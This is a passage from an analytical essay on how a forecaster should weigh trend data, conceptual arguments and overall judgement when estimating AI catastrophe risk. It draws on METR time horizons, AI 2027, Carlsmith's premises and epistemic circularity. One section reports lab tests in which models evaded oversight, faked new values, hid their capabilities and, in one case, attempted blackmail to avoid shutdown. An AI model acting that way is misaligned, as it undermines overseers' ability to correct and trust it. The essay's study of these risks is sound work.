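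The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, but the rate depends on which models the fit includes. The first two columns below are from METR's January 2026 table. The others are calculated starting from the 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, and count 2,000 hours as a year of work.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time to a one-year horizon |
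| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 4.6 years |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | 3.1 years |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 2.1 years |

The choice of row almost entirely determines a forecast for 2028, but it hardly affects the forecaster's claim about 2040. Even if the doubling time lengthened to about 600 days, three times the slowest figure in the table, the horizon would still reach a year of work before 2040.

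The trend has already failed one test, because progress was faster than it implied. In March 2025, METR published a doubling time of about seven months, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour. At that rate, the horizon would have been about 3.3 hours a year later. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, as 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. The old trend would have taken another 13 months to reach 12 hours. That is a large error for a one-year forecast, but it gives the forecaster no reason to lower her P(T).

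The interval from 5 to 66 hours is wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few that could show the upper limit of its ability. Lee quotes a METR researcher who called the measurement "extremely noisy". The human completion times for the long tasks are also less reliable. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that should take a human eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its tracker for new results, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task set. So the trend was hardest to measure as it approached the task lengths that matter for automating whole jobs.

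Some of the recent growth in AI time horizons may come from how they are measured. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. In the reanalysis, difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost linearly elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. In METR's data, GPT-4o, from 2024, has a horizon of about five minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, has one of about an hour. Part of the fast growth since 2024 could therefore reflect models passing through the range where difficulty barely rises.

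The estimates also depend on the set of tasks. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89 without any new models.

A forecaster might also think that the recent pace is temporary. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, takes up a sizeable part of the computing budget. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presented new evidence in November 2026 on the abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added longer and more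 open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially. That isn't good evidence of a slowdown, but the prediction also covers 2027.

### From computing power to test scores

Besides a steady trend, a timeline like the forecaster's requires that more computing power produce better test scores, that better scores mean better work, and that this work eventually amount to human-level AI.

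Computing power and scores have risen together for years, but scores can speed up without faster growth in computing power. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but said this figure was very uncertain.

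The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer a different explanation. Their analysis, which Naam cites in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, suggests that growing spending and other inputs account for much of the acceleration. The cause matters for extrapolation because growth could keep accelerating if AI is speeding up its own development, whereas growth that comes from spending will slow when spending slows.

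The Anthropic study also weakens the claim that anyone can check a trend. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. According to Infobae, METR also noted that the index covers easily verified tasks and could overstate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

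### From test scores to real work

High scores have misled people before. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that by 2018 language models were beating humans on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks. The essay, published in 2025 soon after METR's first time-horizon study, argues that the study provides little evidence about when AI could replace most workers, except against the most aggressive forecasts.

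METR makes a similar point. Its tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can check. The humans it times resemble new hires more than experienced staff, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a system can do a professional's day of work. When METR's researchers judged AI work as a whole instead of using automatic scoring, performance dropped substantially. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin adds that METR's human sample is small and biased, and thinks we can learn almost nothing from the results about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

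That seems too strong, since METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels. But recent evidence suggests a large gap between benchmark results and performance on real requests. OpenAI and Google have published success rates for requests their own staff give to AI systems. Naam estimates that the systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

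The comparison is imperfect because the benchmark figure is an estimate from a general capability index and Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Still, the gap is too large for those adjustments to explain.

A constant gap of a factor of 33 is about five doublings, so it would delay the forecaster's timeline by only 1.2 to 2.7 years at the fastest and slowest rates in METR's table. A difference in growth rates would matter more, and Naam finds that OpenAI's real-world task length grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. Real-world task length would have to double about 13 times, or roughly once a year, to get from 16 minutes to a year of work before 2040. A few months of data are not enough to tell whether it will.

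METR's November update included some of researchers' messier work. In one task, AI systems designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. The systems also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told reporters that he wasn't surprised. Companies can train a model on mathematics or code by checking its answers automatically, but they have no such check for whether a research question is well chosen.

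### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, used METR-style task lengths to describe how AI could automate its own development within a few years. Because the scenario gives dates, readers can check its predictions against events. Two readers who did so in November 2026 reached opposite conclusions.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi judged the scenario slightly too slow. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He read METR's finding of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic as several months ahead of the scenario. Naam judged the scenario far too fast, because its chart had AI systems completing, by late 2026, tasks that take a human months. He estimates that the gap between the scenario and real work is more than a hundredfold.

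Zvi and Naam can both be right, because Zvi is judging the speed of progress on an index and Naam is judging the length of tasks that AI can do at work. Which matters more for human-level AI depends on how much AI can speed up research without doing long tasks by itself. Researchers at Anthropic told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant, so it is at least possible for AI to speed up research a lot while doing only short tasks by itself.

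Careful people also underestimated how fast AI would progress. According to Zvi, METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. These misses support the view that informed judgement can lag behind the data. They are weaker evidence about the forecaster's 2040 claim, since they all concern periods of about a year.

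### How much judgement goes into a model

The calculations behind AI 2027 also show how hard it is to separate a trend from the forecaster's opinions. A critic writing as titotal reviewed the code and write-up of its forecast for superhuman coders (AI that outperforms human programmers). He argued that the model had very little empirical validation and that its structure was hard to justify.

Much of the dispute was about superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. The original model gave this a 45% chance, before counting any help from AI in doing the research. If the first doubling takes 196 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, twenty doublings would take 4.7 years, compared with 10.7 years at a constant doubling time. Infinitely many doublings would take 5.4 years.

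METR found that a constant doubling time fitted its data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which is one kind of superexponential growth. AI 2027 gives a conceptual reason to expect the doubling time to change later. It argues that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks would probably be much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks, because a system that can manage a century of work has few new skills left to learn. Its forecasters conceded that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, though they found titotal's alternative less plausible.

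The authors and titotal also disagreed about where scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, would level off. The authors rejected a fitted curve that levelled off at 0.5, because reference solutions already scored 1.0 and higher scores seemed possible. This sensible correction came from knowledge of the test rather than from the fit. The authors also used considerations outside the data to adjust their estimates of when AI would master the benchmark. titotal objected to this, and the authors defended intuitive adjustments as part of good modelling.

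The authors accepted several of titotal's corrections, including that a graph they had posted didn't represent a typical run of the model, and paid a $500 reward. At first they doubted the criticism would move their overall median much, but they later thought it might. An updated model put the median in 2029 or 2030 but still gave superhuman coders a 25% to 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Without superexponential growth, that chance would be significantly lower, though still above 10% on their other assumptions.

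The forecasters' best defence was that everyone needs some model, and that theirs was the least bad one available. That is a fair reply to someone who prefers an unexplained hunch, but it doesn't make the model's output a measurement. titotal advised looking for plans that would work under extreme uncertainty about the dates.

The dispute means that the forecaster's "trend extrapolation" credence may depend partly on a conceptual argument. If she thinks AI systems will soon learn to pursue goals over very long periods, that belief could raise both her 0.80 and her 0.25. Suppose the errors in those two credences have a correlation of 0.5. With the original standard errors of 0.2, 1.0 and 0.3, the timeline's share of the correction rises from 4% to 11%, and least squares lowers the timeline credence to 0.69 instead of 0.76.

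### Timelines with and without a record

The best-supported timelines predict the same kind of measurement as the trend they extend, over the next year or two. A forecaster has good reason to be confident that AI systems will complete longer benchmark tasks a year from now. She should be less confident about how much longer, because METR's first trend was off by a factor of almost four within a year. Predictions about real work inside AI companies rest on a few months of data, which is enough to correct an estimate of present ability but not to establish a growth rate.

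METR's time-horizon trend can't by itself give a probability of human-level AI by 2040. Suppose the forecaster gives a 0.95 chance that the horizon will reach a year of work by then. That isn't unreasonable, since the trend could slow threefold and still get there, although it assumes that progress won't stall altogether. If human-level AI can't arrive any other way, her P(T) of 0.80 implies a credence of 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, that such a horizon would bring human-level AI by 2040. The 0.84 comes from the same sort of judgement that produced the 95 scattered dates, not from METR's data. Someone who put it at 0.50 would get a P(T) of 0.48 from the same trend.

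A standard error of 0.2 is therefore hard to defend. If she doubles it to 0.4 and keeps the other two at 1.0 and 0.3, and the errors are independent, her timeline credence takes 13% of the correction and falls to 0.67, while the conditional credence takes 80% and falls to 0.082. The timeline credence still moves much less, but only if conceptual argument is as unreliable as a standard error of 1.0 implies.

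## The view that conceptual arguments deserve more trust

A defender of conceptual arguments would instead keep the forecaster's 0.25 for catastrophe given human-level AI and revise her headline p(doom), her timeline, or both.

The first argument for this view is that trend data can't answer every question about risk. METR's time horizons don't show whether people could control a system that finishes year-long tasks, and more data on task length wouldn't show it either. The forecaster may have better evidence for her timeline, but that evidence is about T, and she still needs some way to think about D given T.

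Conceptual arguments also let other people check the reasoning one step at a time, which an overall judgement doesn't. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as separate claims, including that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use, and that some will develop goals that conflict with human ones. A reader can accept one and reject another. Some conceptual arguments also described behaviour years before AI systems showed it.

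### An argument from four barriers

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, reach a p(doom) by listing the ways humanity could survive. They describe four barriers:

- Technical plateau: the science is too hard, and AI systems never become powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make them that powerful.
- Alignment: powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
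- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable systems that have the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity survives if any one barrier holds, so catastrophe requires all four to fail:

P(doom) = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄,

where each f is the chance that a barrier fails if the ones before it have failed.

The paper gives reasons to doubt every barrier. Heavy investment and the use of AI to improve AI count against a technical plateau. A ban would need worldwide agreement, but each country or company would gain by breaking it. The goals of powerful AI systems may conflict with human goals because resources are scarce and people will try to control the systems. More powerful systems need more reliable oversight, and developers who achieve good control will be tempted to give up some of it for more power.

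If each barrier has an even chance of holding, P(doom) is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. The two plateaus determine whether very powerful AI arrives, so they do the work of the forecaster's timeline, while alignment and oversight do the work of her conditional credence. Even odds on alignment and oversight give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is her figure. (The match is loose, because the paper looks ahead thousands of years and defines powerful AI by its ability to threaten humanity's survival.)

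| Chance that each barrier holds | Alignment and oversight both fail | All four barriers fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.49 | 24% |
| 40% | 0.36 | 13% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 6.3% |
| 60% | 0.16 | 2.6% |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.8% |

Changing the probability of every barrier by ten points either doubles p(doom) or cuts it by more than half, yet few people could explain why they give alignment 50% rather than 60%. With a change of twenty points either way, the highest result is 30 times the lowest. Cappelen and colleagues also try 90% and 10% for every barrier, which give a p(doom) of 0.01% and 66% respectively.

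The results spread this far because the table shifts every barrier in the same direction. If the errors in the four factors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the standard error of the product's logarithm would be twice that of a single factor's logarithm instead of four times. But someone who is too gloomy about alignment is probably too gloomy about oversight as well.

Inspecting the steps is still useful. The forecaster's 0.05 and 0.80 imply a conditional credence of 0.0625, which corresponds to a 75% chance of success each for alignment and oversight. Her 0.25 corresponds to 50% each. Her conflict is therefore about whether each barrier's chance is nearer 50% or 75%, and she can read the arguments about each. Her overall judgement gave her no such steps to examine. Inspection also catches errors. The paper says that a 5% to 25% chance for each barrier implies a p(doom) between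 roughly 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be 32%.

### Barriers that depend on each other

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, objects that the barriers are connected. If AI becomes very powerful, people will probably use AI to oversee AI, and that oversight will fail if the AI doing it isn't aligned.

Suppose a person gives oversight a 50% chance of holding, half of it from methods that need aligned AI and half from methods that don't. If alignment fails, only the second half is left, so oversight has a 25% chance of holding and P(doom) becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 9.4%. Grossi also counts a ban on powerful AI as a crude kind of oversight, which is no longer available once the cultural plateau has failed. If the 50% is split equally among these three kinds of oversight, oversight has a one-sixth chance of holding and P(doom) becomes 10.4%.

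This objection doesn't undermine the formula, because each factor is already conditional on the earlier barriers having failed. Grossi argues against the idea that 50% is a neutral starting point for someone who knows nothing. But his own figures rely on a similar idea, that equal ignorance deserves equal probabilities, and he admits this is controversial. He also assumes that the remaining oversight methods are just as likely to work after alignment has failed as before.

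Grossi's point about unknown possibilities is more serious. Cappelen and colleagues suggest adding a barrier for survival stories that their list leaves out. If this extra barrier has a 50% chance of holding, P(doom) falls from 6.25% to 3.1%. If it instead contains four separate stories with a 50% chance each, P(doom) falls to 0.39%. Nobody knows how many such stories there are, so Grossi thinks we probably can't give P(doom) a specific number or even a range.

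In a reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept the philosopher Leonard Dung's related point that their method gives an upper bound, but they doubt that the bound is much too high. They compare the method to predicting whether a friend will come to a party. A host who has listed illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter has covered most of the reasons for staying away. But hosts know these reasons from many past parties, and nobody has yet seen how a species survives the arrival of powerful AI.

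### Carlsmith's chain

Splitting an argument into premises that must all be true can bias the estimate downward. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimates a roughly 5% chance of catastrophe from six premises, but calls this a lower bound because AI systems could cause a catastrophe even if some of the premises were false. He also worries that people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises can push the estimate too low. As a check, he restated the argument with three premises and again got about 5%. But he had tried to keep his numbers consistent between versions, so the agreement is only weak evidence that the number of premises didn't affect the result.

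Carlsmith's result is about as sensitive as the one from the four barriers. The product of his last five premises is 8%. If the final premise stays at 95%, raising the other four by ten points each makes the product 16%, and lowering them by ten points each makes it 3%. Using his own low and high estimates for the premises, Carlsmith got an overall probability ranging from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood, and by May 2022 it was above 10%.

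Long chains can also go wrong because their steps are correlated. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal recalls that in 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by splitting the race into six stages and giving him a 50% chance of surviving each. Trump won, and titotal thinks the most likely mistake was ignoring the correlation between stages, since a candidate who gets through one is probably stronger than he looked. Carlsmith describes the same danger in his own chain, because it is hard to fully imagine the world in which the earlier premises have come true.

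In 2023 a panel of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions, gave probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises. They were more worried than he was about the first three, including the difficulty of alignment (58% against his 40%). But they gave only a 5% chance that misaligned systems which had already done great damage would go on to disempower humanity, against his 40%. Their overall probability was 1%. The two sides didn't converge after seeing where they disagreed, and Carlsmith moved only a little towards the panel's numbers.

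### What Omohundro got right

Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper on "AI drives" is a good test of whether conceptual arguments can predict how AI systems will behave. He argued that AI systems would develop certain drives even if nobody programmed them in. His example was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to play chess well. It would have reason to improve itself, protect itself, guard its goal against changes and acquire resources, because each would help it play better.

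Armstrong and colleagues separate two claims in this argument. They consider the weak claim, that an AI system of a generic design could develop these drives, nearly certain. Each step makes the system better at its original goal, so nothing in its programming rules the drives out. The strong claim, that such systems would very likely develop them, needs further assumptions.

One reason for doubt is that humans are intelligent and have goals, yet many turn down powerful careers and some have no wish to become more rational. Omohundro expected AI systems to turn themselves into strict maximisers of a single measure of value, because others can exploit the inconsistencies of a less consistent system. But a system that doesn't fully understand its own values could lose some of them by doing this, and it might prefer to stay as it is if the losses from being exploited were small. Even a system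 with all of Omohundro's drives might not have them strongly enough to sacrifice everything else.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that power may be useful for many goals without agents pursuing it, and that agents may pursue it without going so far as to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that the case for catastrophe needs the strongest claim, that agents will permanently disempower humanity in pursuit of power, and that the leading arguments establish only weaker ones.

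Cappelen and colleagues can accept much of this, because their calculation doesn't depend on the strong claim. They treat the usefulness of power as one of several reasons to lower the estimated chance that alignment holds, perhaps by a few percentage points. A system's wish to preserve itself would also be more dangerous if people constantly replaced it and frustrated its goals. Their argument is easier to defend than Omohundro's strong claim, but the size of the reduction remains a matter of judgement.

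### What laboratory findings and incidents add

By 2025, researchers had seen some of this behaviour in leading AI models. Cappelen and colleagues cite tests in which models tried to escape oversight, pretended to accept new values or hid how capable they were. One model attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down.

These findings support Omohundro's weak claim, because a single case is enough to show that something can happen. They are much weaker evidence for the strong claim. Researchers often design such tests to bring out bad behaviour, so the rate in a test isn't the rate in ordinary use. The behaviour may also have a different cause from the one Omohundro proposed. A model trained on human writing might resist shutdown because people and fictional machines do, rather than because it has worked out that survival serves its goals. In that case, Omohundro would have predicted the behaviour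 for the wrong reason, and his argument would be a poor guide to what more capable systems will do.

Thorstad (2026) accepts that AI systems can learn goals their makers didn't intend, but says no known example comes close to the degree of misalignment a catastrophe would require. For example, a system that values green tea slightly too much is misaligned but threatens nobody. He also asked the chatbot GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence, because a system may not act the way it says it would in a hypothetical case.

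Laboratory tests leave open whether the behaviour appears only under artificial conditions, and incidents in real use can answer that doubt. But these incidents are evidence mainly about the early steps towards catastrophe. If they raised Carlsmith's credence that alignment is much harder than misalignment from 40% to 60%, the product of his five premises after the timeline would rise from 8% to 12%. Certainty about that premise would raise the product only to 20%, unless the evidence also raised his credences in the later premises, which concern a trillion dollars of damage and permanent disempowerment.

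An incident can lower one of those later credences. Carlsmith expects serious failures to prompt recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents held back nuclear power. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident may be one of the most plausible routes to a ban. Grossi points out that a failed attempt at a ban could make things worse, because people would have spent less time learning to control the systems that eventually arrived. So an incident is good evidence that a behaviour occurs, but its effect on the forecaster's 0.25 depends on how she expects people to respond.

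### Do such arguments forecast badly?

AgentMa (2026) argues in *But AI is Different* that conceptual arguments for AI risk are hard to test because they share a premise that can always be used to defend them. When a critic appeals to history, the defender answers that AI is different. If the critic says limited computing power is holding AI back, the defender says a more capable system will find a way around the limit. No observation of today's systems counts against these claims, because the defender can assume a future system as powerful as necessary. AgentMa thinks this is why informed people have credences as far apart as 0.01 and 0.5.

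AgentMa adds that philosophical arguments of this kind have a poor forecasting record. AgentMa quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on the Russian revolutionaries, who debated the future intensely but overlooked what now seems most important for economic development, such as voluntary exchange and entrepreneurial innovation. AgentMa also notes that scholars still disagree about what ended slavery, despite having full archives, and argues that if people can't explain the past with so much evidence, they should expect to do worse at predicting something unprecedented.

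These examples are suggestive, but the post includes no count of successes and failures, and other examples support the opposite view. Armstrong and colleagues found that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticisms of early AI research were very prescient. The predictions made for the Dartmouth conference, which launched the field, were wildly inaccurate, although Armstrong and colleagues think they would have looked like the most reliable available.

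Vivek S, a commenter on the post, replied that conceptual thinking has no good alternative for a question such as how likely human disempowerment is. He may be right, but the best method for a hard question can still be very unreliable. If an easier question has a much better method, the forecaster may have most reason to revise her 0.25. Vivek S also thinks history alone can't show whether AI will automate all intellectual work, so on his view her timeline needs some conceptual argument too.

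Whether evidence can move an argument depends on how a person uses it. Suppose that before 2008 the forecaster had read Omohundro and held the same 0.25. She might have said that if human-level AI was going to end in catastrophe, there was a 0.95 chance that earlier systems would show some of his drives, and otherwise a 0.75 chance. By Bayes' theorem, seeing the behaviour would raise her credence to

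(0.25 × 0.95) / (0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.75) ≈ 0.30.

If the behaviour had not appeared by a date she had set, her credence would have dropped to 0.0625. So people can test an argument like Omohundro's, provided someone states the chances in advance. Seeing the behaviour raises her credence only from 0.25 to 0.30, because she also expected it in most of the safe futures.

### The gap between experts and superforecasters

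In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought subject experts and superforecasters together to forecast threats to humanity and try to change each other's minds. The median estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, as quoted by titotal, were 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. The two groups still disagreed substantially after arguing.

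The medians differ by a factor of about eight, so at least one must differ from the best-supported figure by a factor of about 2.8 (the square root of eight) or more. In natural logarithms, that is an error of about 1.0, the same as the standard error the forecaster gave her conditional credence. We can't tell from the medians alone which group was wrong, and both could be too high or both too low.

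The gap also doesn't measure conceptual argument alone. The question covered the whole risk up to 2100, so the groups could have differed about when powerful AI would arrive as well as what it would do. They may also have relied on overall judgement, which can give very different answers depending on how a question is worded. Carlsmith says the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being worried about it, and something similar may be true of many experts who study the subject. Superforecasters, meanwhile, have proved their skill mostly on questions with much earlier deadlines. Still, the tournament is evidence against the hope that people who can inspect the same steps of a conceptual argument will end up with similar numbers.

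### Trusting the direction more than the number

titotal thinks estimates of existential risk are so uncertain that they are more likely to confuse people than to inform them. That is a fair complaint about the numbers, but an argument can be reliable about the direction in which to revise a credence without being reliable about how far. To get a conditional credence as low as 0.01, the forecaster would need to give alignment and oversight a 90% chance each. The objections to both barriers are a good reason to avoid that much confidence, and this conclusion doesn't depend on choosing 50% over 60%. Even at 70% each, the conditional credence is 0.09.

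Direction alone can't resolve her conflict, because the arguments are consistent with both 0.25 and 0.0625. She also needs a standard error. If her figures for alignment and oversight could each be off by up to ten points in the same direction, her conditional credence could be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.36. That is a standard error of about 0.4, which would make conceptual argument as reliable as her timeline after the increase from 0.2. But Carlsmith and Lifland went through the same premises and got 8% and 46% for the part after the timeline, so at least one of them is off by a factor of at least 2.4. If her figures could be off by up to twenty points, the range is 0.09 to 0.49 and the standard error is closer to 1.0, which seems more realistic.

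The same evidence counts against the reliability of her overall judgement. A standard error of 0.3 for her overall estimate of 0.05 looks far too small when experts and superforecasters differ by a factor of eight on a similar question. If she raises it to 1.0, keeps the standard errors of 0.4 for the timeline and 1.0 for the conditional credence, and treats the errors as independent, least squares gives 0.72 for the timeline, 0.13 for the conditional credence and 0.095 for p(doom). Her p(doom) nearly doubles because she now trusts her overall judgement less, even though her opinion of conceptual argument hasn't changed.

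## The view that no ranking of reliability escapes circularity

The forecaster has now revised two of her three standard errors, which changed her p(doom). She did this by looking at past forecasts, comparing other people's numbers and judging which cases resembled hers. A sceptic can reply that if she shouldn't trust a process until she knows it is reliable, she shouldn't trust the process she used to rate the others either, and any check on that process would need a check of its own.

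### Using perception to check perception

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, worked through this problem for the senses. Suppose someone wants to use perception's track record to show that it is reliable. She collects beliefs that people formed by looking and listening, and counts how many were true. One of Alston's examples is the belief that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. To find out whether it was true, somebody has to look. A camera doesn't help, because somebody has to look at the photograph, or at the output of any instrument that reads it. Even if 97% of the beliefs turn out to be true, she has relied on perception to check them.

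Her premises don't include the claim that perception is reliable, so she hasn't simply assumed what she wanted to prove. But she can't accept those premises without relying on perception in practice. Alston calls an argument epistemically circular when it supports the reliability of a source with premises that rest on that same source. He thinks memory, introspection and reasoning are plausibly in the same position.

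He includes inductive reasoning, which matters for forecasting because anyone who uses a track record to rate the next forecast assumes that the past is a guide to the future. Trend extrapolation relies on the same assumption. Someone who doubted all induction couldn't use a forecasting record to support trend extrapolation or any other process.

### Roxanne's fuel gauge

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel found the same fault in a case where an outside check is easy, which Briesen's *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* describes step by step. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no reason to think it reliable or unreliable. Each time she sees that it reads full, she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was right that time. After many such readings, she infers from the gauge's perfect record that it is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping.

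Vogel was criticizing process reliabilism, Goldman's view of justification. Roxanne's eyesight, gauge, deductions and inductions are all reliable, so her conclusion that the gauge is reliable seems justified on this view, although she never checked the fuel level any other way. If the needle had been stuck at full, she would still have recorded a match between the gauge and the tank every time.

Cohen gives a version with coloured cards in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*. A person sees a card that looks red, concludes that it is red, and notes that his colour vision worked. After going through the pack, he infers that his colour vision is reliable, which Cohen considers absurd. Melchior reports in *Easy knowledge, closure failure or skepticism* that Cohen thinks the problem affects every theory on which people can learn from a source before they know it is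 reliable.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* connects the obvious fix, demanding proof of reliability first, to an ancient puzzle called the problem of the criterion. If a person has to know that a source is reliable before she can learn from it, and can only find that out by knowing that some of its outputs are true, she can never start. A second source doesn't help, because the same demand applies to it. Melchior concludes that we must accept that Roxanne gains knowledge, deny that people always know what they correctly deduce from things they know, or become sceptics, and that all three options are unattractive.

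A forecaster can also bootstrap by rereading her old arguments about AI risk and marking each one as sound because it still convinces her. She will give herself a high score whether or not the arguments were any good.

### One forecast, many processes

Even someone with an honest record has to decide which process that record belongs to. Goldman conceded that people can describe a process too narrowly or too broadly, and the philosophers Earl Conee and Richard Feldman developed this into the generality problem. In their example, as Briesen retells it, Smith looks through a closed window, sees a maple and believes that there is a maple nearby. Her process can accurately be described as forming a belief about maples from a particular kind of image on the retina, which sounds very reliable. Since the window glass is solid, it can also accurately be described as identifying the species of a tree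 behind a solid obstruction, which sounds very unreliable.

The forecaster's timeline credence of 0.80 belongs equally to several types of process. If she calls it extrapolation, its record includes every extrapolation anyone has ever made. If she calls it extrapolation of computing trends, its record includes the success of Moore's law. But she is also extrapolating beyond the data, to a kind of system that nobody has built, which puts her credence in the same class as the 95 scattered predictions of when human-level AI will arrive. Suppose she would give it a standard error of 0.2 under the computing-trends description and 0.6 under the beyond-the-data one, and keeps the original standard errors of 1.0 for her conditional credence and 0.3 for her headline figure. Least squares would then revise her timeline credence to 0.76 under the first description and 0.57 under the second.

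Briesen thinks a good solution to the generality problem has to fit the verdicts we already accept, so that Smith's belief about the tree comes out justified and Roxanne's belief about her fuel gauge doesn't. This is reasonable in those cases because almost everyone agrees about the verdicts, but people dispute the verdicts on AI forecasts. If someone picks the description of trend extrapolation that makes it look as reliable as she already thought it was, the result only reflects her own opinion.

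### Judging a method by its answer

The circularity is easiest to miss when a person judges a method by the number it produces. The forecaster might call conceptual argument unreliable because it makes the risk of catastrophe look far too high. If she thinks that estimate is too high because her overall judgement gives 0.05, she is using one of the competing processes to judge another. People who worry more about AI can make the same mistake in the other direction, dismissing overall judgement as complacent because it gives a lower figure than the arguments they find convincing.

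This can change her p(doom) without any new evidence. Suppose she starts with the standard errors she last settled on, 0.4 for the timeline and 1.0 for each catastrophe credence, which gave a p(doom) of 0.095. If she then takes the conflict with her headline figure as a sign that conceptual argument is worse than she thought, and doubles its standard error to 2.0, her p(doom) falls to 0.065. But least squares had already used the conflict, so she has counted it twice. The conflict was also just as much a reason to doubt her overall judgement. If she doubles the standard errors of both catastrophe credences, her p(doom) is 0.099, almost the same as the original 0.095.

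Trusting a method because it agrees with the headline number is the same mistake. Suppose she finds a second conceptual argument that puts the chance of catastrophe given human-level AI at 0.0625. Multiplied by 0.80, this gives 0.05, which matches her p(doom). She decides that the argument is sound because of the match, and then cites it in support of her p(doom). If she went through arguments until she found one that fitted, the match is no evidence for either. It would be some evidence if she had chosen the argument before doing the multiplication.

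People can sometimes reject a method because of its answer without circular reasoning. If a thermometer in a living room reads 300 degrees, we know it is broken because nothing in the room is on fire. The forecaster could likewise reject a method that had given a 90% chance of AI catastrophe by 2020, since no catastrophe occurred. In both cases, the evidence against the answer is independent of the methods being compared.

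When two people use different methods for everything in dispute, there may be no such evidence. Lynch and Silva (2016), in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, imagine Susan, who trusts her senses in the usual way, and Sally, who concludes from every experience that she is in a simulation and that the thing she seems to see isn't there. Sally still acts as if what she sees were real, so her beliefs never get her into trouble. Each can build a track record that vindicates her own method. Lynch and Silva think nobody could blame Susan for becoming less confident when she realises this.

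### Three ways to justify a probability

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no estimate of the chance of extinction from AI has a justification that a sceptic should accept. They think a forecaster could justify an estimate to a sceptic in only three ways.

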